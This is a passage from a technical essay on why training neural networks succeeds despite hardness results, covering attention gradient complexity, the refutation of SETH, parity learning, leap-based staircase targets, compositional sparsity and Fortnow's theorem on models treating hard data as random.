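Engineers have also moved away from piecewise-linear activations. Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-3 used GELU, a smooth curve close to ReLU, and trained well. Meta's Llama models use SwiGLU, which multiplies one signal by a smooth function of another. In exact arithmetic, multiplying signals lengthens numbers much as squaring does, so SwiGLU would be a strange choice if engineers had picked activations to make exact gradients easy to compute.

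Doron-Arad and Mossel leave open how to classify the exact GELU and sigmoid functions, but they note that computers evaluate rounded approximations of these functions, for which backpropagation takes polynomial time.

The bit model still usefully corrects the theorems about exact training by showing that, for ReLU networks, the extra difficulty of ∃ℝ comes from allowing numbers that no computer can store. But it doesn't explain why gradient descent succeeds. Even if every gradient is quick to compute, NP-completeness leaves open whether a reasonable number of steps will lead to good weights.

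### The cost of attention

A gradient can take polynomial time and still be expensive. Language models rely on attention, an operation in which each token (a word or part of a word) gathers information from the others. Each token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of $d$ numbers. The output for token $i$ is an average of the values $v_j$, weighted by how well its query $q_i$ matches each key $k_j$:

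$$\text{output}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}\,v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{d}.$$

A text of $n$ tokens has $n^2$ scores $s_{ij}$, so the standard method performs ten billion comparisons for a text of 100,000 tokens. Backpropagation through attention also takes quadratic time. Both $n^2$ and $n$ are polynomial, so theorists distinguish them with fine-grained complexity, which studies the exponent.

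Alman and Song (2024), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Gradient Computation for Training Large Language Models*, studied the gradient of a one-layer attention network. They let $d$ grow like $\log n$ and let $B$ bound the size of the entries in the matrices that produce the scores. If $B$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$, their algorithm approximates the gradient very accurately in nearly linear time. If $B$ grows faster, no algorithm can do this in time $n^{2-q}$ for any fixed $q>0$, assuming the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). They had earlier found nearly the same threshold for the forward pass.

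Small entries help because a short polynomial then approximates the exponential function well. Suppose each query $u$ and each key $v$ is a single number of size at most 1/2. Then $e^{uv}$ is within 0.4% of $1+uv+\frac{1}{2}u^2v^2$, and the sum of this expression over all the keys is

$$n + u\sum_j v_j + \tfrac{1}{2}u^2\sum_j v_j^2.$$

The computer sums the keys and their squares once, and then needs only a few operations for each query, so it never computes the $n^2$ scores. The gradient combines the attention weights with other matrices in a more complicated way, and Alman and Song used tools from tensor algebra to get the same speedup.

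The trick fails when entries are large. Scores can reach $B^2$, and once $B^2$ exceeds $\log n$, a single token can outweigh all the others together. In a text of a million tokens, for example, one token with a score of 14 outweighs the rest combined if they all score 0. Attention can then pick out the best match for a query, so a fast algorithm for attention would also find the closest pair between two large sets of points. Under SETH, finding that pair takes nearly quadratic time.

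Later papers extended both halves of the result. *Multi-Layer Transformers Gradient Can be Approximated in Almost Linear Time* (2024) extends the fast algorithm to networks with many layers, though a lack of computing power prevented tests on large language models. *Training Tensor Attention Efficiently* (2024) studies attention that compares tokens in threes, where the threshold between almost linear and cubic time lies near the cube root of $\log n$. *Computational Limits of Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA) Fine-Tuning for Transformer Models* (Hu, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar threshold for LoRA, which adapts a trained model by adjusting small added matrices.

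The early lower bounds ruled out only very accurate approximations, or applied only to inputs with extremely large entries. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap for the forward pass. If the values lie between 0 and 1, an algorithm that ignores its input and always answers 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2. The paper proves that, under SETH, no algorithm running in time $n^{2-q}$ can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs when $B$ is of order $\sqrt{\log n}$.

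These bounds also concern the worst case, and Haverbeck and colleagues acknowledge that fast approximations can work well on typical inputs. Aliakbarpour, Braverman and colleagues (2026) report in *Support Basis* that the entries in real language models are rarely small enough for Alman and Song's fast method, and they propose another way to split up the calculation. Engineers still train large models with quadratic-time algorithms.

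### After the fall of SETH

SETH is the hypothesis that trying every assignment is close to the best way to solve $k$-SAT, the generalisation of 3-SAT to clauses with up to $k$ alternatives. More precisely, for every $\epsilon>0$ there is some $k$ for which no algorithm solves $k$-SAT with $n$ variables in time $2^{(1-\epsilon)n}$. The weaker exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is that 3-SAT takes time $2^{cn}$ for some $c>0$.

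Both hypotheses are false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm for 3-SAT whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$. An internal Claude model found its core on 16 October 2026 with no human input. OpenAI announced a similar algorithm that works for every fixed $k$. Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as roughly

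$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The saving grows very slowly with $n$. For a million variables, $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is still about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, ignoring the hidden constant. But any such saving refutes ETH, and therefore SETH. Simpler proofs soon followed, including one that Cook (2026) reported on 28 November in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

The usual reduction behind the bounds on attention turns $k$-SAT into a problem about pairs. It splits the $n$ variables into two halves, lists the $2^{n/2}$ assignments to each half, and records which clauses each assignment fails to satisfy. The formula has a solution if and only if some assignment from the first list and some assignment from the second have no failed clause in common. This is the Orthogonal Vectors problem, and checking all pairs takes about $2^n$ steps. An algorithm that took only $N^{1.9}$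 steps on lists of length $N$ would solve $k$-SAT in about $2^{0.95n}$ steps. Under SETH that was impossible, but the new algorithms are even faster than that for large $n$, so a faster method for comparing pairs would no longer contradict anything.

The lower bounds of Alman and Song and of Haverbeck and colleagues have therefore lost the assumption they rest on. But a faster algorithm for $k$-SAT does not give a faster one for attention, so near-quadratic time may still be necessary, and theorists are looking for other grounds to believe it. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) recovers the hardness of Orthogonal Vectors from a new hypothesis about formulas whose clauses get longer as the number of variables grows, a case OpenAI's guarantee does not cover. The bounds of Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with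 Any Temperature*, rely on the hardness of that problem. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) instead studies lower bounds for Orthogonal Vectors that need no hypothesis, but only for circuits with a fixed number of layers.

The refutation also affects two results about training and learning. Froese and Hertrich's lower bound on the time needed to train networks with four hidden neurons assumed ETH, so it is no longer supported. Blanc and colleagues assumed a randomised version of ETH to show that learners with too little data need exponential time on their artificial problem, but a learner can now find the formula in its data and solve it in less than exponential time. Brunner, Demaine and Frei (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose using an older and weaker assumption instead, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. It remains plausible and still gives slightly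 weaker lower bounds for many problems, but it is too weak to separate $n^2$ from $n^{1.9}$ by the route through pairs. The NP-hardness theorems need only P ≠ NP, which the new algorithms leave open, as Cook (2026) notes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

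## The view that real data have structure that the hard cases lack

Gradient descent cannot learn every target that a network can compute, no matter how large the network is or how little computation its gradients take. Furman and colleagues use this fact to test theories of deep learning. They consider a theory adequate only if it identifies a property that practical targets have and unlearnable ones lack.

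Theorists have proposed several properties that real data may have and the hard cases lack. Parity functions are the standard test case, because we can calculate exactly why gradient descent fails on them.

### Why gradient descent cannot learn parity

If each of the $n$ input bits is $+1$ or $-1$, the parity of a subset is the product of those bits, which is $-1$ when an odd number of them are $-1$. The learner sees random inputs with their labels and has to find which of the $2^n$ possible subsets produced the labels.

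If the inputs are uniformly random, any two different parities are uncorrelated. For example, $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ agree when $x_2=1$ and disagree when $x_2=-1$, so they agree half the time. The same holds for every pair, because the product of two parities is the parity of the bits that only one of them uses. A guess that gets 29 of 30 relevant bits right therefore agrees with the labels half the time, just like a guess that gets none right.

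Gradients carry almost no information about the target for the same reason. Take the squared loss, halved for convenience, and let $g(x)$ be the slope of the network's output $f(x)$ with respect to one weight $w$. Averaged over all inputs, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,g(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[y\,g(x)\big], \qquad g(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial w}.$$

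Only the second term, the correlation between $g$ and the labels $y$, depends on the target. The $2^n$ parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of $g$'s correlations with them add up to the average of $g^2$, just as a vector's squared coordinates along perpendicular axes add up to its squared length. No function can therefore correlate noticeably with more than a few parities.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) turned this into a bound in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. If the average squared size of all the slopes $g$ together is at most $G^2$, the variance of the gradient across the possible targets is at most $G^2/2^n$. The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights, and for common classification losses as well as the squared loss.

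With $n=30$, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most about $G/32{,}768$. An average over a batch of $b$ examples has a random error of around $G/\sqrt{b}$, so detecting this part would take a batch of about a billion examples, which is roughly the number of different 30-bit inputs. But Gaussian elimination can find the subset from little more than 30 examples.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of $10n$ ReLU neurons on random parities. Such a network can compute any parity of its inputs. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $n$ grew, and at around $n=30$ the networks did no better than chance. The task is hard because the subset is unknown. If the target is always the parity of all the bits, an engineer can choose a network that can learn it, such as a recurrent network.

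### Kearns's theorem

Kearns proved a more general result in the 1990s, that no efficient statistical query algorithm learns the class of all parity functions. The theorem does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption. Furman and colleagues apply it to deep learning.

The answer to a statistical query is a number that is the same for every parity, plus the query's correlation with the target. If answers are correct only to within 0.001, then by the argument about squared correlations, the learner may receive that same number for all but at most a million parities. Such a reply rules out at most a million candidates. With $n=100$ there are about $10^{30}$ parities, so a learner needs about $10^{24}$ queries to be sure of finding the right one.

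The theorem applies to full-batch gradient descent modeled as a statistical query algorithm. This explains why gradient descent cannot efficiently learn all the parities, even though a ReLU network with a number of neurons proportional to $n$ can compute any one of them.

### Small batches and precise arithmetic

One objection to that model is that engineers compute gradients from small batches. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that SGD with one example per step can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities, which full-batch gradient descent with a modest amount of noise cannot learn.

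The proof constructs a network whose initial weights already contain circuits for some other learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. A gradient from a single example can reveal that example, so the network can store examples in its weights and run the algorithm on them. The initial weights don't depend on the target, so they don't contain the answer in advance.

*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* extends the result to larger batches. Suppose a learner knows, to within 0.004, what fraction of the 100 examples in a batch have 1 as their first bit. The true fraction is a multiple of 0.01, so rounding gives the exact count. The learner can count the examples that begin with a particular string of bits in the same way, and lengthen the string until only one example in a batch matches. Other entries of the same batch's gradient provide the remaining bits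 of that example.

Whether SGD can imitate any efficient learner depends on the batch size $b$ and the rounding error $\rho$ of the gradient. It can if $b\rho < 1/8$. If $b\rho^2$ is larger than roughly the logarithm of the product of the number of weights and the number of steps, SGD is no more powerful than a statistical query algorithm. With batches of 1,000, the first condition needs about 13 binary digits of precision. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have 24, so much real training satisfies it. With 8 digits, the same batch size satisfies neither condition, and meeting the second would take batches well above 65,000.

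Arithmetic alone therefore doesn't limit real training to what statistical queries can learn. The initial weights matter more. Engineers start from random weights, which contain no ready-made learning program, and the networks of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made no progress on 30-bit parities despite using SGD. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that randomly initialised networks fail on such targets even without added noise. Nobody has proved this in general, so the evidence for a parity barrier for ordinary SGD comes from both theorems and experiments.

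### Targets that depend on few inputs

Parity becomes easier if only a few bits matter. Thirty bits have only 4,060 subsets of size three, so the same bound allows a signal of about $G/64$ instead of $G/32{,}768$. Abbe and Sandon show that noisy gradient descent can learn random products of $k$ bits efficiently if and only if $k$ stays constant as $n$ grows.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested whether ordinary networks learn such sparse parities without any hint that few bits matter. They tried inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant, and batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. They also varied the loss function, the initial weights and the architecture, from ReLU networks to a single neuron with a wave-shaped activation. For every combination in the main set of 15 architectures, at least a fifth of the runs at some step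 size reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Small transformers also learned the parities, but needed batches of at least 16.

The loss usually stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly. Three results suggest that SGD wasn't just wandering at random until it hit the answer. Random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs that started from the same weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. Beyond a certain width, wider networks didn't learn any faster.

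The calculation behind the sudden drop can be done by hand in a small case with five input bits, the target $x_1x_2$, and a single ReLU neuron whose five weights all equal 1. Barak and colleagues use a loss that rewards agreement between the output and the label, $-y\,f(x)$. Averaged over the 32 inputs, its slope is $-3/16$ for each of the two relevant weights and $+1/16$ for each of the other three. The first step therefore raises the relevant weights and lowers the rest. The loss barely changes, since a single ReLU neuron cannot compute $x_1x_2$, but the relevant weights are already larger than the others.

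This difference shrinks as $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes about $n^{k-1}$ examples. With a thousand bits, that is about a million examples for three relevant bits and $10^{27}$ for ten. The experiments roughly followed this kind of growth on small problems, but the exponent grew as $n$ increased. Barak and colleagues' proof that ReLU networks learn sparse parities requires very large batches and particular initial weights, although batches of one example also worked in practice.

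The assumption that labels depend on few inputs passes Furman and colleagues' test because it excludes parities of half the bits. But it can't be the whole explanation, since a photograph's label depends on thousands of pixels.

### Staircases

A target can also be easy because it contains simpler targets that lead up to it. Compare

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 \qquad\text{with}\qquad x_1x_2x_3.$$

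Both targets depend on the same three bits. In the first target, $x_1$ correlates with the label, so the gradient reveals it from the start. Among inputs with $x_1=1$, the target is $1+x_2+x_2x_3$, so a network that already uses $x_1$ gets a clear signal about $x_2$. When $x_2$ is also 1, the target is $2+x_3$, which reveals $x_3$. In the second target, setting $x_1=1$ leaves $x_2x_3$, which correlates with no single bit, so the network has to find all three bits together.

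Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure the difference with a quantity they call the leap. To find it, write the target as a sum of products and add the products one at a time, in the best possible order. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any product brings in. They conjecture that ordinary networks trained by SGD on random bits learn a target with leap $L$ in about $n^{\max(L-1,\,1)}$ steps, if the number of relevant variables stays constant. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the conjecture gives these numbers for 100 bits:

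| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ | 1 | 100 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 3 | 10,000 |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 3 | 10,000 |
| $x_1x_2x_3x_4$ | 4 | 1,000,000 |

Intermediate terms can greatly reduce the number of steps. A product of ten bits on its own takes about $100^9 = 10^{18}$ steps to learn. If the target also contains the product of five of those bits, the leap falls from 10 to 5, and the number of steps falls to about $100^4 = 10^8$.

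Kernel methods need on the order of $n^3$ examples or features to learn a target whose longest product has three bits, whether or not the target has a staircase of shorter products leading up to it. The leap therefore captures an advantage of real networks that the theory of very wide networks leaves out.

The conjecture excludes specially built networks like Abbe and Sandon's and a negligible set of exceptional targets. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for a class of targets on Gaussian inputs, using networks with one hidden layer and a modified SGD that trains the layers separately. They also trained a network with 300 hidden neurons on a target that depends on 14 of 100 bits, with successive terms adding one, four, four and five new bits. The loss fell in stages, and the longest plateau came before the leap of five.

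Two papers build on this work. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyses a target that is the sum of two ReLU neurons with Gaussian inputs. The direction halfway between the two neurons has leap 1 and the direction that separates them has leap 2, so gradient descent finds the halfway direction first and only later separates the two neurons. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) studies hierarchical staircases, in which the steps build on one another through many levels. Staircases on a fixed number of variables are a two-level case.

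A parity of half the bits has a leap of $n/2$, so this property also excludes the hard targets. But its definition assumes independent random bits or Gaussian inputs, and natural data look like neither.

### Parts that correlate with the answer

Some targets built from logic gates have a related property. With random inputs, the answer to "($x_1$ and $x_2$) or ($x_3$ and $x_4$)" is "yes" with probability 5/8 if $x_1$ is on and 1/4 if it is off, so the label is correlated with each input and each "and" gate. If every gate is replaced by "exactly one of the two", the circuit becomes a parity, and the answer is "yes" with probability 1/2 whatever the value of any single input or first-level gate.

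*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019), by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, studies tree-shaped circuits whose gates correlate with the label. For some input distributions, training one layer at a time with gradient-based methods learns deep circuits that shallow networks cannot express efficiently. The correlation lets each layer learn something useful before the layers above it are trained.

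The correlation depends on the inputs as well as the circuit. Suppose the target is the product of four independent bits, each equal to $+1$ with probability 0.9. Each bit averages 0.8, so the average label is $0.8^3 = 0.512$ when $x_1=1$ and $-0.512$ when $x_1=-1$. An irrelevant bit has no effect on the average label, so the relevant bits can be identified even though the target is still a parity. Even for a parity of 30 such bits, the two averages differ by about 0.003, which a few million examples are enough to detect. Barak and colleagues cite several papers, including *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, in which networks learn parities because the input distribution is favourable. Parity is hard for gradient descent only when the input distribution hides the relevant bits, as the uniform distribution does.

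### Compositional sparsity

A more ambitious proposal covers every function that computers can evaluate in a reasonable time. In *A Perspective*, Poggio (2026) calls a function compositionally sparse if it breaks down into steps that each use only a few variables. The definition is meant to avoid the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the number of parameters needed to approximate a general function as its number of inputs grows. By a standard estimate, approximating a general smooth function of 1,000 variables to within 0.1 can take around $10^{1000}$ parameters. If the function consists of two-input steps, each step takes on the order of $10^2$ parameters.

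Poggio argues that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, because a computer works in small steps. In *Position* (2025), Poggio, Danhofer and others argue that any theory of deep learning must include this property.

Compositional sparsity is too general to exclude parity, because a computer can find the parity of 30 bits with 29 multiplications of two numbers each. Furman and colleagues show the same thing with tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in small groups along the branches of a tree. These networks can compute any parity, yet by Kearns's theorem gradient descent still can't learn all parities efficiently. Furman and colleagues suggest that the difficulty can come from very flat saddle points of the loss. Compositional sparsity therefore explains how a network of reasonable size can represent a target, but not how training finds the weights.

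Poggio's formal definition also requires a fixed number of layers of steps, which would exclude long parities. It would also exclude most functions that can be computed efficiently, because a fixed number of layers can use only a limited number of variables. With two inputs per step, for example, three layers can use at most eight. The claim that all efficiently computable functions are compositionally sparse would then be false.

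Poggio also argues that a network can learn the whole function if the data show what the individual steps do, because each small step is easy to learn on its own. Poggio suggests that predicting the next word in a text provides such data. On this argument, success depends on what the training data show about the steps as well as on the target.

### Training on intermediate steps

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the effect of showing a network the intermediate steps of a task. Each input was a group of $k$ small images, each containing one straight line. The label was the parity of the number of lines that sloped in a given direction. One part of the network scored each image separately, and another combined the scores.

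Trained only on the final labels, the network learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even after 20,000 steps. When it was also trained on the slope of each line, it learned the task within 2,500 steps for every number of images tested. Both versions had the same architecture, so the difference came from the extra labels. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimated that, without the extra labels, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio at the start of training was extremely small for three or more images.

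The same trick works for long parities. Suppose a learner sees 30 random bits and, after each bit, the parity of the relevant bits so far. Each running parity equals either the previous one or the previous one times the new bit, so the learner needs to find at most two relevant signals among no more than 59 to predict it. There are 1,711 such pairs, whereas without the running parities the learner would have to find one subset out of about a billion.

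People often write down intermediate steps, as Guerzhoy noted in reply to the claim that human behaviour is unlearnable. Worked solutions, proofs and commented code all give a language model something like the running parity. This is a plausible reason language models learn skills that would be very hard to infer from questions and final answers alone. It doesn't explain why image classifiers learn successfully, since their training data contain only photographs and labels.

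### Evidence from natural data

In a 2017 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the same image network on photographs with their true labels and on photographs with random labels. It fitted both sets almost perfectly, but made good predictions on new photographs only when it had been trained on the true labels. The network and the training method were the same, so the difference came from the relation between images and labels. The experiment does not show what makes that relation learnable.

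Researchers have found more specific evidence by examining the insides of trained networks. Olah and colleagues traced connections in an image classifier and found neurons that detect windows, wheels and car bodies feeding into a neuron that detects cars. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It first memorised its training examples, and much later began to answer new ones correctly. By then it represented numbers as positions on a circle and added them by combining angles, much as one adds hours on a clock. Barak and colleagues saw the same delay, known as grokking, when they trained networks on sparse parities with limited data.

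Findings like these have led some researchers to hypothesize that deep learning is a form of program synthesis. On this view, training searches for short programs made of simple, reusable steps, and it succeeds because natural data come from processes that such programs describe well. The hypothesis would explain why the same architectures work for images, text and proteins, and why networks trained separately often develop similar internal features. It would also explain why training behaves differently on true and random labels, because no short program produces random labels.

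The evidence that gradient descent finds short programs that fit the data is uneven, because researchers have a full account of only a few trained networks, mostly small ones. The hypothesis also has to explain how changing weights continuously can find a program, which is discrete. A more basic difficulty is that a parity has a very short program, consisting of a list of bits and an instruction to multiply them. If gradient descent simply found short programs that fit the data, it would learn parity. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't separate real data from the hard cases, and neither does compositional sparsity, because parity has both properties.

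The hypothesis is more plausible if incomplete versions of the right program already predict better than chance. A car detector that recognises only wheels does so, and adding windows improves it, whereas a parity program missing a single bit does no better than chance. Low leap and correlated gates are precise versions of this condition for artificial targets. The condition seems likely to hold for photographs and text, but the evidence is indirect, because nobody can write those targets as a sum of products and calculate the leap.

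### Predictions

The claim that networks learn structured targets is circular if "structure" means whatever makes a target learnable. The leap avoids this problem because one can calculate it before training. For targets built from random bits, it predicts which variables a network will learn first and roughly how long each stage will take, and the 300-neuron experiment matches these predictions. It also predicts that adding intermediate terms or labels will speed up learning, as it did in the experiment with lines.

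Poggio predicts that if the functions transformers learn consist of steps that each have few inputs, engineers should be able to remove most of the weights in the feed-forward layers with little loss of accuracy. The number of weights left for each neuron should depend on the number of inputs per step, not on the width of the layer. Poggio cites reports that engineers can remove up to 99% of a language model's weights in some cases.

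An experiment could refute the prediction about width. But Poggio adds that the pruning has to follow the underlying structure of the function, so a failed attempt might only mean that the engineers removed the wrong weights. We would also learn little about training from a successful attempt, because a network that computes a 30-bit parity needs few connections too, and gradient descent cannot find them.

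No one has yet made a comparable prediction for natural data, such as measuring a property of a new kind of image or text and calculating from it how many examples it will take to learn. Barak and colleagues leave open how far their results carry over to real tasks, and whether tasks in language or programming contain subtasks that resemble parity. Some text clearly does contain such subtasks. Many download pages print a cryptographic checksum, a string of characters calculated from every bit of a file, and a partly correct calculation gives no clue to the right string.

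## The view that models treat what they cannot learn as chance

A language model that reaches a checksum on a download page cannot calculate it, but still has to give every possible next character a probability. Its best option is to make them all equally likely. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, argues that this use of probability lets machine learning cope with complicated data, because a model can treat the answers to hard problems as random instead of solving them. Computational Complexity's *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) compares this to a coin toss, which people call random because working out the physics would be too complicated.

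### Computable and samplable distributions

A next-token predictor reads the text so far and gives a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to the tokens in a text yields the probability of the whole text, so the predictor defines a distribution over texts. Fortnow calls a distribution computable if an efficient algorithm can find the cumulative probability of any text, meaning the total probability of all texts that come before it in dictionary order.

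Efficient next-token predictors define exactly the computable distributions. Suppose a model writes three bits, and we want the total probability of every string before 101. It is

$$P(0) + P(1)\,P(0\mid 1)\,P(0\mid 10).$$

The first term covers the four strings that begin with 0, and the second covers 100. For a string of 1,000 bits, this method needs at most 1,000 terms, although a vast number of strings may come before it. We can also compute next-token probabilities from cumulative ones. All the texts that begin with the same words sit next to one another in dictionary order, so subtracting one cumulative probability from another gives the probability of that beginning. Dividing two such probabilities gives the probability of the next token.

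A distribution is samplable if an efficient program can turn random bits into texts that follow it. Every computable distribution is samplable, because a program can draw one token at a time. But if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, then some samplable distributions are not computable.

Let $f$ be a one-way function, and let a program pick a random $x$, compute $f(x)$, and write down $f(x)$ followed by $x$. The program is fast because it starts with $x$, but a predictor reads $f(x)$ first and must then predict $x$. The blog post *Paper Review* explains that if the distribution of the program's outputs were computable, we could invert $f$ one bit at a time. We would check whether any output beginning with $f(x)$ and then a 1 has nonzero probability. If so, we would keep the 1, and otherwise we would write a 0, then repeat for the next bit. Finding a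 200-bit $x$ would take 200 steps.

Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give an example in English. A program can easily write "The prime factors of 8633 are 89 and 97" by choosing the two primes and multiplying them. A predictor that has just read "The prime factors of 8633 are" must factor the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently when the primes have hundreds of digits. The difficulty comes from the order of the words, since a predictor could learn to write "89 times 97 is 8633" without factoring anything.

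Models need the narrower class because people use them to continue text. A program that can only produce whole texts from scratch doesn't help someone who asks a question, because that person supplies the beginning and wants the rest.

### Pseudorandom generators

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. More precisely, the probability that a test outputs 1 differs between the generator's strings and truly random strings by at most a negligible amount, one that shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every $c$, where $n$ is the length of the output. Fortnow allows any polynomial-size circuit as a test. Such generators exist if one-way functions do.

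Suppose a pseudorandom generator stretches 256 bits into a million. It can produce at most $2^{256}$ of the $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible strings, so a truly random string is almost certainly not one of them. Yet no efficient test can tell the generator's output from a truly random string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that quicksort, a sorting method that makes random choices, must therefore run nearly as fast when the generator supplies those choices as when they are truly random. Otherwise, its running time could be used to tell the two apart.

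The generator's distribution is samplable, since a program can pick a seed and stretch it, but it isn't efficiently computable. An efficient algorithm that found the probability of any string would distinguish the generator's output from random strings, because it would give a positive number for everything the generator produces and zero for nearly every random string.

### Fortnow's theorem

Let $\mu(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to a string $x$ of $n$ bits. The model's loss on $x$ is $\log_2(1/\mu(x))$, the sum of its losses on the individual bits. The uniform distribution gives every string probability $2^{-n}$, so its loss on every string is $n$.

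Fortnow's theorem covers every model that a polynomial-size circuit can compute and that gives every string at least some exponentially small probability. Language models meet the second condition because softmax, the function that produces their probabilities, never outputs zero. By the theorem, if such a model's average loss on a generator's output is at most $n$, its distribution is almost exactly uniform. The best such model has a loss of at most $n$, since the uniform distribution already achieves $n$.

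The proof uses the model's loss as a test, just as quicksort's running time can be used as one. An efficient algorithm can compute the loss, which never exceeds some polynomial in $n$, so its average must be nearly the same on the generator's strings as on truly random ones. Otherwise, the loss could be used to tell them apart. The model's average loss on truly random strings is therefore at most $n$ plus a negligible amount. No model can average less than $n$ on these strings, and the excess over $n$ measures the model's distance from the uniform distribution, so that distance is negligible.

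The same reasoning applies to a single bit. A model that gives the first bit a 60% chance of being 1 has an average loss of 1.03 bits on a fair coin, compared with 1 bit for an even guess. The 60% guess would have a lower loss than the even guess only if the generator's first bit were 1 noticeably more than half the time, and then anyone could tell the generator's output from random bits by counting how often the first bit is 1.

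Fortnow's conclusion is stronger than the assumption about the generator. The generator's output resembles random strings only to efficient tests, and a test with unlimited time could tell the difference by trying every seed. The model's distribution is so close to uniform that no test could tell the two apart, however long it ran.

### An encrypted message inside an email

Suppose a model trains on emails that each contain 1,000 ordinary words, and it predicts those words with an average loss of 3 bits per word, the lowest any predictor could achieve. One email in a hundred also contains an encrypted message of about 100 words, or 500 characters. The sender encrypts it by flipping its bits wherever a generator's output has a 1, with a new 128-bit seed each time. The result appears in the email as 1,000 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f).

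The model can learn the ordinary words, and it can learn that a block of digits follows a phrase such as "encrypted message". Inside the block, its best efficient strategy is to give each of the 16 possible digits a probability of about 1/16, for a loss of 4 bits per digit and 4,000 bits for the block. This follows from a more general version of the theorem in *Paper Review*. If no efficient test can distinguish the data from some computable distribution, then the best efficient model is very close to that distribution. In this example, the distribution consists of ordinary emails with truly random digits in the blocks.

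A predictor with unlimited time could read part of the block, try every seed until one turned the digits into English, and then predict the rest as easily as ordinary text. The block contains at most 428 bits of information, 128 for the seed and about 300 for the message, so the efficient model's loss on it is more than nine times as high as necessary.

The average loss hardly shows this failure. The efficient model averages 3,040 bits per email, only 1.2% more than the predictor with unlimited time, which averages about 3,004. Yet the efficient model has learned nothing about the contents of the encrypted messages. If it writes such an email, it fills the block with random digits. Nobody without the seed can distinguish these digits from a real encrypted message, but a recipient who tries to decrypt them gets gibberish.

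A language model can therefore be accurate and useful even if its data contain problems that no efficient method can solve. This removes part of the apparent conflict between hardness theorems and successful training, but it doesn't explain how gradient descent finds good weights for the learnable part, which in this example is nearly all of the data.

### Guesses that anyone can check

Random digits are a good substitute for encrypted ones because readers without the seed cannot tell them apart. But anyone can check a random guess at a number's prime factors by multiplying them. A model that cannot factor would, at best, give plausible primes roughly equal probabilities, and its answers would almost always be wrong.

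Cao and Vempala prove a theorem that at first seems to rule this out. They show that one of the recurrent networks that minimise next-token loss produces text that no test of limited size can tell from the training data by looking at $k$ tokens at a time. If a test could tell them apart, a slightly larger network could use it to adjust its probabilities and reduce its loss. So if a slightly larger network has almost the same loss, the smaller one passes every such test. A small test can check factors by multiplying them, so the network would have to get them right.

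The two results are consistent because Cao and Vempala's bound on the network's running time grows exponentially with $k$. For answers with hundreds of digits, the network could take longer than factoring by brute force. The theorem also assumes that training minimises the loss for a given network size, which is the task the NP-hardness theorems are about.

### The best model and the trained model

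Fortnow's theorem doesn't show that gradient descent reaches the near-uniform distribution. A large network might memorise the encrypted messages in its training data and then make overconfident predictions on new ones. If it gave one digit a probability of 1/2 and split the rest evenly among the others, its average loss would be 4.66 bits per digit, compared with 4 for the uniform distribution. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that does worse than uniform.

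Sometimes no efficient learner can find the best model. Fortnow's example uses a cipher with the same secret key throughout the data. Each training example is an encrypted block followed by the original block, which is random. In AES, a widely used cipher, each block has 128 bits. A model with the key stored in its weights could decrypt the first block and predict the second perfectly, so its loss would be only the 128 bits for the first block. An efficient learner that found this model from examples would have broken the cipher, so if the cipher is secure, no efficient learner can get much below 256 bits.

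Any model that training could produce would have to treat the second block in this case as chance, but the best model does not. The same is true of parity labels when the model is trained by gradient descent. Fortnow's theorem concerns data that no efficient predictor can predict, whatever its weights, so it covers neither case.

### Circuits and hidden reasoning

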